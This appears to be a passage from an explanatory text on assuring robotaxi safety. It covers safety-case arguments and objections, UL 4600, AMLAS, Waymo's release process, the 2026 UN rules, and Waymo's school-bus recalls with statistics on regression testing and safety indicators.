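
An assessor could object that ten misses are too few to support claim 1b. Even if the lidar shared 26% of the camera's misses, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no overlap in ten. The developers can answer this with more data, since 29 camera misses with no overlap would be enough.

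A more serious objection concerns how the developers know who was on the road. If they compiled the list of pedestrians from the taxi's own camera and lidar detections, the list would omit anyone both channels missed, and the test would show no joint misses however many there were. Engineers call this an undercutting objection because it gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, without showing that the claim is false. A video of a pedestrian whom both channels missed would be a rebutting objection, because it would be evidence against the claim itself.

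The developers could pay people to mark every pedestrian in raw video. In 10,000 hours of video they would find about 20,000. If the taxi had detected all of them, the rule of three would limit joint misses to one in 6,700, which is 500 times weaker than claim 1. Supporting claim 1's limit this way would take 5 million hours of video. The objection therefore defeats the case as written, even though every test in it succeeded.

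### UL 4600's prompts

An assessor can question only what is in the safety case or what somebody notices is missing. UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, addresses omissions with long lists of prompts covering hazards, road users, faults and events in a product's life that developers have tended to overlook. Whoever writes a safety case must always respond to some prompts, but may set others aside by recording an acceptable reason. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test.

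For the taxi, a prompt about unusual pedestrians might lead the authors to ask whether the 6 million encounters included anyone lying in the road. A prompt about maintenance might lead them to consider that a technician could scratch the lidar's cover while cleaning it. UL 4600 also lists faulty kinds of argument, such as treating an accident-free record as proof of safety.

The lists come from past experience, so they help most with oversights somebody has already made, and much less with the heavy tail of surprises nobody has met. A hurried team can also answer every prompt with a sentence and learn nothing. UL 4600 therefore requires an independent assessment of the case. It also has developers attach safety performance indicators to the case's claims. These indicators are measurements that would show a claim failing in service.

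Choosing a useful indicator takes research. In work that the European Commission presented in October 2026, researchers tested how well indicators separate crashes from normal driving, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN documents on vehicle rules. An indicator's score is roughly how often it ranked a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832.

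### AMLAS, stage by stage

Claim 1a depends on a trained network, and the University of York has published a method for arguing about such components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), known as AMLAS, divides the work into six stages. In each stage the developers produce specified documents and use them to fill in a template argument.

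| Stage | What the developers do | For the taxi's camera network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the component, its surroundings and the safety requirements that the system's designers have given it | It may persistently miss one pedestrian in 333,000 |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into requirements on the model's performance and robustness | Separate limits for rain, darkness and half-hidden people |
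| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data, with separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Enough wheelchair users and road workers in each set |
| 4. Learning | Train and test candidate models, and record the reasons for each choice | A note on why the team preferred a smaller, faster network |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on data that its developers have not used | Encounters from streets the developers never saw |
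| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model, test it in the whole system and plan for its wrong outputs | A check that the car's computer still processes ten frames a second |

If the model fails in stage 5, the team goes back to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more data or to ask the system's designers for a looser requirement. The separation between stages 4 and 5 matters most for the assessor. Developers who adjust the network after seeing the verification results have used the verification set as training data, even if the training program never processed any of its images.

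AMLAS shows where an argument needs evidence, but whoever writes the argument must decide how much is enough. It also starts from a requirement that somebody else has derived, so if the figure of one in 333,000 is wrong, all six stages can succeed and the taxi will still be unsafe. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS for SMIRK, their simulated braking system, and still recorded a requirement as met when their results showed it was not.

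Stage 1 is also difficult for an end-to-end network, because it has no separate pedestrian detector to describe. At the UN in October 2026, Japan listed related problems with such systems, including poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. It proposed considering whether these systems need their own requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### How Waymo approves a release

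Waymo has published its method in more detail than its rivals have. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) takes the absence of unreasonable risk as the main claim and sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the car's equipment and design, such as when a worn memory cell weakens the brakes. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, even if nothing has broken. In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi service, such as when a passenger opens a door into traffic.

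Favarò and colleagues treat the safety case as changing over time. Before a release, the company has only predictions about how the software will perform on public roads. Afterwards it can compare those predictions with what happened and gain or lose confidence in its methods. The researchers also describe a credibility assessment in which reviewers work down from the main claim to check whether the argument is coherent, and up from the evidence to check whether each result is trustworthy and relevant.

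*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company decides whether to release a new version of its software. The company assesses the risk that would remain after release, using a set of criteria that includes predicted collisions, compliance with traffic rules, encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, and cybersecurity. Specialists report on the criteria, and more senior people weigh the results, rather than relying on a single number, and approve or reject the release.

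Using several criteria makes it harder for a good average to hide a particular weakness, such as braking later for cyclists. But the method relies on the judgment of the people who weigh the criteria, and they work for the company that wants to release the software.

Outsiders can check whether Waymo's published method makes sense and compare its claims with crash reports and recall notices. But they can't read the complete safety case or find out which thresholds a release had to meet, by how much it passed, or who objected. In June 2026, for example, Waymo approved a software remedy for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. The reviewers in June must have either missed the remaining problem or accepted it. These would be different failures of the release process, and the public record doesn't show which occurred.

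### The UN rules of June 2026

Safety cases became part of international vehicle regulation on 24 June 2026, when the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Governments voted on the same technical rules twice because two treaties with partly different members govern vehicle standards.

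Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template with no direct legal force. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA explains that each member is expected to start its national process for adopting some or all of a new regulation, and to give written notice, with a reason, if it finds that it cannot. China has told the UN that its own rules will build on the regulation and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

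UN Regulation No. 185 is part of a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. It was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member governments six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. An approval will not by itself allow a driverless car onto public roads. According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation gives countries a common basis for issuing their own national approvals.

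The rules cover systems that do all the driving within a defined domain, including those that can hand control back to a person. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written by lawyers before the vote, sets out the manufacturer's main duties. The manufacturer must show, in a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The company must also have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding risks, assigning responsibility and controlling changes. UN News (2026) adds that the management system must cover the product's whole life and pass an audit.

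Manufacturers are expected to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and their test environments must meet credibility criteria. For the example taxi, that should mean showing that the simulated car stops in the same distance as the real one. Authorities check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover the situations it could reasonably foresee, and may run their own tests to confirm its results.

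In its comments on the draft, Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report required after approval. The manufacturer must notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical events, and report periodically on broader trends. The car must also record safety-relevant data.

The regulators chose this approach over fixed pass marks, and it leaves the central comparison open to interpretation. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises two ways to do this, which are to model a reference driver and compare the car with it, or to describe how such a driver behaves. The choice could decide the result in a case like that of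 the child struck in Santa Monica, because a model of reactions alone would not account for the car's speed before she came into view.

Work on the details continues. An accompanying guidance document, dated 13 November, explains how to structure a safety case and what evidence to supply. In October the British delegation raised the possibility of new requirements for cars that do not get the expected remote support, which was the problem in the San Francisco blackout.

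Mutual recognition also makes every country dependent on the authority that grants the approval. In January, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities would also apply to those receiving an approval from elsewhere, and the British representative answered that they apply only to the granting authority. If one authority has few machine-learning specialists and accepts a weak safety case, other countries may recognise the approval without examining the case themselves.

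### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and lights. No federal official approves a model before it goes on sale. As of May 2026, there was no federal safety rule for automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA can investigate a defect and require a recall, but usually after the cars are on the road. States can require permits, as California does.

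An authority working under Regulation 185 could raise the objection to the taxi's list of pedestrians before approval, and refuse approval until the developers had an answer. In the American federal system, the first official to raise it might be an investigator after a collision. But the American system doesn't delay a good car while officials learn how to assess it, and Waymo's recalls show that the regulator can reach an entire fleet within weeks.

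Consumer Reports wants independent assessment if NHTSA adopts safety cases. It warns that they could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding that its product is safe enough. NHTSA has so far chosen voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it opened a year-long consultation, with safety cases, remote assistance and road works among the possible chapters. Members of Congress have proposed many bills that could create a federal framework, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

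### The case against safety cases

Leveson, who developed STPA, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and give too little weight to contrary evidence. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. A team can honestly carry out every test in the taxi's safety case and still never check which pedestrians are missing from its list, because finding any would weaken its case.

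The Nimrod Review, a British official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, describes a safety case that missed a fatal fire risk. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently helped to produce the aircraft's safety case. Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had left over 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. He concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

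A robotaxi company with hundreds of millions of good miles may be tempted to reason in the same way.

Defenders of safety cases usually answer that an independent assessor can correct the authors' bias. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave severely criticised for signing off the work. An assessor needs enough time, expertise and access to disagree, and should preferably work for a client other than the developer.

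A full safety case can run to thousands of documents. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, suggests giving the regulator a shorter safety case report because the full case may be impractical to scrutinise. But the developer chooses what goes into the shorter report, so an assessor could also trace a random sample of claims back to the raw data. If 5% of the evidence is faulty, checking 60 items has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty item. This tests how carefully the developer prepared the case, but 60 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding a single fatal flaw among 2,000 items. The assessor should therefore also check the assumptions that would do the most damage if they were wrong.

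In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that a safety case's writers actively search for objections and record in the case how they resolved each one. A later reader can then see that someone questioned the list of pedestrians, and judge the answer. The writers may record only objections they can easily answer, so at least some should come from people whose job is to find flaws in the case.

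A third reply is to state how confident the authors are in each step. If a main claim needs 20 supporting claims, each with 99% confidence, and the doubts are independent, the confidence that all 20 are true is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, which is lower than a reader might expect. But Graydon and Holloway (2017) found that published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments could give implausible results. The numbers are more useful for finding the weakest step than for deciding whether the car may drive.

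### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor can do much of the assessment of a safety case with a few requests. If an answer leaves the main claim unsupported, the assessor should reject the case, however good the rest of it is.

| Ask to see | Reject the case if |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, with its domain and software version | The evidence comes from another version and nobody has analysed the differences |
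| The source of each numerical limit | The developers chose the limit after seeing the results |
| How someone established what was really on the road in each test | The list came only from the sensors under test |
| Results for each group of people and each condition | The developers have only averages |
| The evidence that backup channels fail separately | The developers cite only the difference in technology |
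| What the fleet does if remote assistance is overloaded | The plan assumes that an agent always answers |
| The objections, who raised them and who closed them | There are none, or the person responsible for the launch date closed them |
| The observations that would make the company stop the service | The company has not decided on any |

The example taxi fails on the third request. The video review supports only a claim of at most one joint miss per 6,700 pedestrians. At that rate, and with the same assumptions as before, 100 taxis each driving ten hours a day would kill someone about every 67 days. The true rate may be far lower, but the developers have not shown that it is. The assessor should refuse driverless operation but could let the company continue with trained drivers at the wheel. The developers could then fit the cars with a separate thermal camera that plays no part in the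 driving, and use it to look for pedestrians whom both channels missed.

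## Correcting faults after the cars are on the road

A safety case covers one version of the software, but a robotaxi company may replace that version several times a year. Some new versions correct faults found in the fleet, and others introduce faults. In 2025 Waymo released a version that corrected a fault and another that introduced one, and both affected how its cars behaved around school buses.

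### Fault removal and maintainability

To remove a fault, engineers traditionally reproduce the failure, diagnose its cause, correct it, and check that the correction hasn't broken anything else. Avižienis and colleagues call the last step non-regression verification, a regression being the loss of something that used to work. In the earlier example of the worn memory cell, the technician tests the repair by writing 60 to the new chip and reading back 60. The old chip failed on that input every time, so one correct reading shows that the fault is gone. The technician then repeats the other brake tests to check for regressions.

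Engineers often measure maintainability by the average time a repair takes. If a taxi's lidar fails once in 2,000 working hours and takes 10 hours to replace, the taxi is available 2,000/2,010, or 99.5%, of the time. If the repair takes 100 hours, availability falls to 95%. When the fault is in shared software, the repair time should be counted from the first failure anywhere in the fleet until the last car has the correction, because any car without it can repeat the failure.

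Makers of conventional cars mostly finalize the design before sale and presume the car safe from then on. Recalls are an exception, and they require owners to bring their cars to a workshop. A robotaxi operator usually owns its cars and can update the software in all of them within days, so it can keep improving their safety after release. But each update weakens the safety evidence from miles driven with older software, and a bad update can reach every car. The operator may also be tempted to release software with known weaknesses because it expects to correct them later.

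### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. Children were getting off, the bus's red lights were flashing, and its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its whole left side. The local television station WXIA-TV broadcast a video, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

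NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The company's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A new version, dated 20 August, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

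In dependability terms, the car's mistaken calculation that it was blocking someone was the error, and driving on was the failure. The fault is harder to locate, because the feature had caused no known trouble before August and the new prediction method may have been better on average. The problem came from combining them, so a team that tested only the prediction software could have missed it.

| Date | Event | Days since the first known event |
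|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August version broadly | – |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo traces to the fault | 0 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a correction | 38 |
| 5 November | The first cars receive it | 44 |
| 17 November | The last cars receive it | 56 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 cars | 79 |

The repair took 56 days. Waymo spent 38 of them noticing the problem, diagnosing it and deciding what to do, and only 12 installing the software. Waymo had corrected every car before it filed the recall, so the recall was a formal record of the defect and its remedy.

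Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Austin's school district counted 19 incidents since the start of the school year, but its total included every recorded violation, not just citations attributed to the fault. In one incident, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

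The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*. Waymo refused at a meeting in November, a district police official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026). He said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a $300 ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo paid its tickets on time, but its cars' software changes only when the company releases a new version.

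In 2026, by contrast, Waymo limited where its cars could drive while it worked on the problems with flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. A similar restriction in Austin would have cut service by about eight hours a day, including both rush hours.

### What happened after the update

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in December 2025 that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation. The district disagreed and told NHTSA of five incidents in November that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). These incidents are weak evidence that the update failed, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17 and some of the cars may have had the old version.

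Later incidents are stronger evidence. Education Week (2026) reported in January that the district's count had risen to 23 and that violations had continued after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of them, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from the opposite direction on East Oltorf Street in Austin and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but an agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past.

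This was probably a different fault from the one Waymo had corrected in November, although the violation would have looked the same to a bystander. The car stopped and requested help, evidently because its software could not identify the scene with confidence, and a person then gave it the wrong answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so Peña's comparison with human drivers could be true even though the car broke Texas law. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not determine the probable cause.

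On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 cars to investigate whether an earlier recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that draws on the filing, reports that the agency found "a large number of reported incidents" and that most of them happened after 17 November 2025. The filing lists eight citations from the Austin district, but the total is confidential.

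| Question | On record | Waymo's position | NHTSA's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did cars pass stopped buses after the update? | Yes, including the car on East Oltorf Street | It has made "significant improvements" | Most of the incidents it identified came after the update |
| Why? | In one case, a remote agent gave a wrong answer | The August 2025 software caused the earlier incidents | The query will look for the causes of the later ones |
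| Has it stopped? | No public count settles this | It has received no citations since March 2026 | It has reached no finding |

NHTSA's statement shows that the November update didn't eliminate the problem, but it may still have made violations rarer. The August version was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between the update and the query. Suppose there were 18 incidents in the first period and 22 in the second. Most would have come after the update, but the rate would have fallen from 2 a week to about 0.6. If all 22 happened before March, however, they occurred within about 13 school weeks, and the update would have reduced the rate only to 1.7 a week. Only the confidential counts and dates could show which case is closer to the truth.

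Waymo's statement about citations has a similar limit, because a citation requires a camera or witness and an officer who decides to issue it. Waymo's recall report describes a car that slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) and passed a bus on 22 September 2025 but received no citation. Schools also close for much of the summer. Still, the districts' cameras had caught many earlier violations, so if the statement is accurate, several months of school without a citation suggest that something improved. Waymo and the Austin district collected data on the buses' light patterns in December 2025, which may have led to a later and more effective correction.

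### When is a learned behaviour fixed?

Waymo and NHTSA define the problem differently. Waymo's recall report describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus and then proceeded too early. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers any car that passes a bus while the stop arm is out or beginning to extend, or while passengers are getting on or off. An update could therefore correct every case Waymo describes and still leave violations that meet NHTSA's definition. The car on East Oltorf Street arguably fits both definitions, since it stopped and then proceeded, but it proceeded for a different reason from the one in the recall report.

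Engineers can also replay the 12 encounters that led to citations and check that the new software waits in each. This is like reading 60 back from the new memory chip, but it proves much less, because the next bus will be on a different street in different light. A learned behaviour can therefore be called fixed only when the rate of violations has fallen below a stated limit.

Suppose the cars committed one violation per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses before a fix. By the rule of three, about 3,000 encounters without a violation after the fix give 95% confidence that the rate has fallen, but they don't show by how much. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a violation.

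| Result on the road | What it shows with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 encounters, no violation | At most 1 in 330, so no evidence of improvement |
| 3,000 encounters, no violation | Below the old rate of 1 in 1,000 |
| 4,750 encounters, one violation | Below the old rate of 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 encounters, no violation | At most 1 in 10,000 |

If 200 taxis in a city each meet one stopped bus per school day, they reach 3,000 encounters in three school weeks. They need 150 school days, most of a school year, to reach 30,000, and the company will probably have changed the software again by then.

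The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent and alike. If the taxis pass the same 50 bus stops every morning, 3,000 encounters provide much less information than 3,000 independent ones would. Three thousand encounters on straight streets also wouldn't test the situation in Atlanta, where the car approached from the side. The company should set a minimum number of encounters for each kind of situation that matters, such as side streets, darkness and wide roads where the bus is on the far side.

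In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Outsiders need the same number to turn a count of violations into a rate.

### How a repair can break something else

Retraining can cause a regression, as with the toy pedestrian detector described earlier (0.6 × legs + 0.5 × upright shape − 0.4 × wheels, with a threshold of 0.5). Lowering the wheels weight from 0.4 to 0.3 makes it detect the person pushing a bicycle. But the change also raises the score of a parked bicycle with bags and a tall child seat (0.6 for legs, 0.9 for upright shape and 1 for wheels) from 0.41 to 0.51, so the taxi now brakes for it.

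Retraining a network can change all of its weights, so if the new examples are mostly school buses, the network may get worse at recognising things the examples no longer include, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers reduce it by mixing old examples with the new ones, but they still have to check the retrained network.

The usual check is a regression suite, a library of recorded and simulated situations that every new version must handle before release. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 50,000 situations and the new one fails 60. The new version fails less often overall, but ten of its 60 failures may be in situations that the old version handled correctly. Engineers should examine those ten individually. If they all involve stopped school buses, the company should hold back the release, whatever the total.

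A test suite can miss a rare regression. If it contains 200 encounters with stopped school buses and the new version drives past one stopped bus in 1,000, the suite has only an 18% chance of revealing the problem. Developers can simulate several thousand variations of each encounter, with different streets, speeds and light. The suite must also run the whole driving system, because the August 2025 fault arose from how two parts of the software interacted.

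Staged release limits the harm from regressions that testing misses. The operator installs the new version in a few cars and waits before updating the rest. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 taxis, each taxi meets one stopped school bus per school day, and the new version illegally passes one in 1,000 of these buses. In ten school days, the whole fleet would commit about 30 violations. A first group of 150 taxis would commit 1.5 on average, with a 78% chance of at least one. The operator could then return those taxis to the old version if a person or an automated check noticed the violation.

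Waymo deployed its August 2025 version broadly about a month after the version's date. The first violation that Waymo traces to it happened after that deployment, so either the fault didn't appear in the early cars or nobody noticed it. Those cars may have encountered few school buses, because many American schools reopen after the summer in August or early September. An operator that installs a new version in July learns almost nothing about how it handles school buses, even if the cars drive many miles.

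### A safety performance indicator for the example taxi

Companies that wait for a television report or a citation learn of a problem late. UL 4600's safety performance indicators are meant to reveal it earlier. The company sets a threshold for each indicator and decides in advance what to do if the measurement crosses it. In the example taxi's safety case, the company claims that the taxi persistently misses at most one pedestrian in 3.3 million. An indicator for that claim might look like this.

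| Part | For a fleet of 4,000 taxis |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Pedestrians whom a taxi first reports after the point at which it had to brake, although they were at least half visible before then |
| Expected count | At most one in 41 days, because the fleet meets 80,000 crossing pedestrians a day |
| Threshold | Four in any 41 days |
| Response to each event | Engineers review the recording within a day |
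| Response at the threshold | All taxis slow to 25 km/h in the conditions that the events share, or everywhere if there is no clear pattern, and the company releases no software except corrections |
| Return to normal | Someone outside the development team accepts new evidence for the claim |

If the taxis missed pedestrians exactly as often as the limit allows, they would have about a 2% chance of four or more misses in a given 41-day period. At ten times that rate, they would reach the threshold of four misses after about 16 days on average. On the earlier assumptions, four misses would cause an average of 0.2 deaths, so the company would probably act before anyone died.

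The indicator works because a taxi that misses someone at 30 metres will often detect them at 10. Software can then go back through the recording to find when that person first became visible. People the taxi never detects would be missing from the count unless it hit them, so the company needs a second source of data, such as the separate thermal camera suggested earlier for checking the safety case.

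Waymo evidently has some measurement of this kind for school buses. It says its engineers found the fault in October 2025 while analysing an increase in how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm extended. Its recall report gives no threshold for that rate and mentions no response planned in advance. A threshold that triggered an automatic restriction might have stopped the cars from driving near school buses weeks before the correction was ready.

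### What regulators can do

Crash reports are one of NHTSA's main sources of information. A standing order from 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. In Santa Monica, the agency opened an investigation on the day it received Waymo's required report of the collision with a child. The order does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, so NHTSA had to rely on a media report in the Atlanta case.

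Once NHTSA has opened an investigation, it can demand information. In a December 2025 letter, it asked Waymo for video, software versions and the role of remote assistance in each incident, and warned of civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, also asked whether Waymo had stopped driving during school hours and whether it planned a recall.

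A software recall can be useful even when the cars already have the correction. The 2025 recall committed Waymo in writing to a cause, a remedy and a completion date, so NHTSA could separate incidents before 17 November from those after it. The agency's query now depends on that comparison. If the agency concludes that the remedy was inadequate, it can press for a new or wider recall. Waymo has said that it supports further discussion of recall procedures for automated driving software that companies can update over time, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

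State authorities can restrict operations more directly. California's 2026 rules on "do not enter" zones, for example, allow the DMV to restrict a company's permit instead of suspending it. A restriction can target the problem more precisely than the full suspension that Cruise received in 2023. When the DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, the company kept providing over half a million trips a week on surface streets, according to CBS News. Waymo has to show that its correction works before the restriction ends, whereas in a recall query the cars keep driving while NHTSA looks for evidence that the correction failed.

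Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can send the company a notice of noncompliance. These notices could give the DMV a record of violations that don't cause crashes, though only those that officers see.

### Can a car have a defect that appears only sometimes?

A traditional defect, such as a brake hose from a bad batch, affects particular cars, and a mechanic can find it. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 cars in its school-bus recall had the defect, which was a tendency to pass stopped buses illegally in certain circumstances. Most of the cars had probably never done so.

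US federal law counts a defect in performance as a defect, and in 1975 an appeals court held, in a case about General Motors truck wheels, that a significant number of failures in normal use can establish one. NHTSA therefore doesn't have to identify a faulty weight or line of code, which suits learned components. But it does have to decide how many failures are significant for a behaviour that updates may never eliminate.

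Suppose a later update reduces violations to one in 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses. A fleet of 3,000 taxis that each meet one such bus a day over a 180-day school year would have 540,000 encounters and about 54 violations. A regulator who counts incidents would probably still find a defect, while one who compares rates might not if human drivers pass stopped buses more often. Doubling the fleet would double the violations to 108 a year with the same software, so an acceptable car could be classed as defective under a limit on total incidents just because the company bought more of them. A limit on violations per encounter would avoid this but let the yearly total grow with the fleet.
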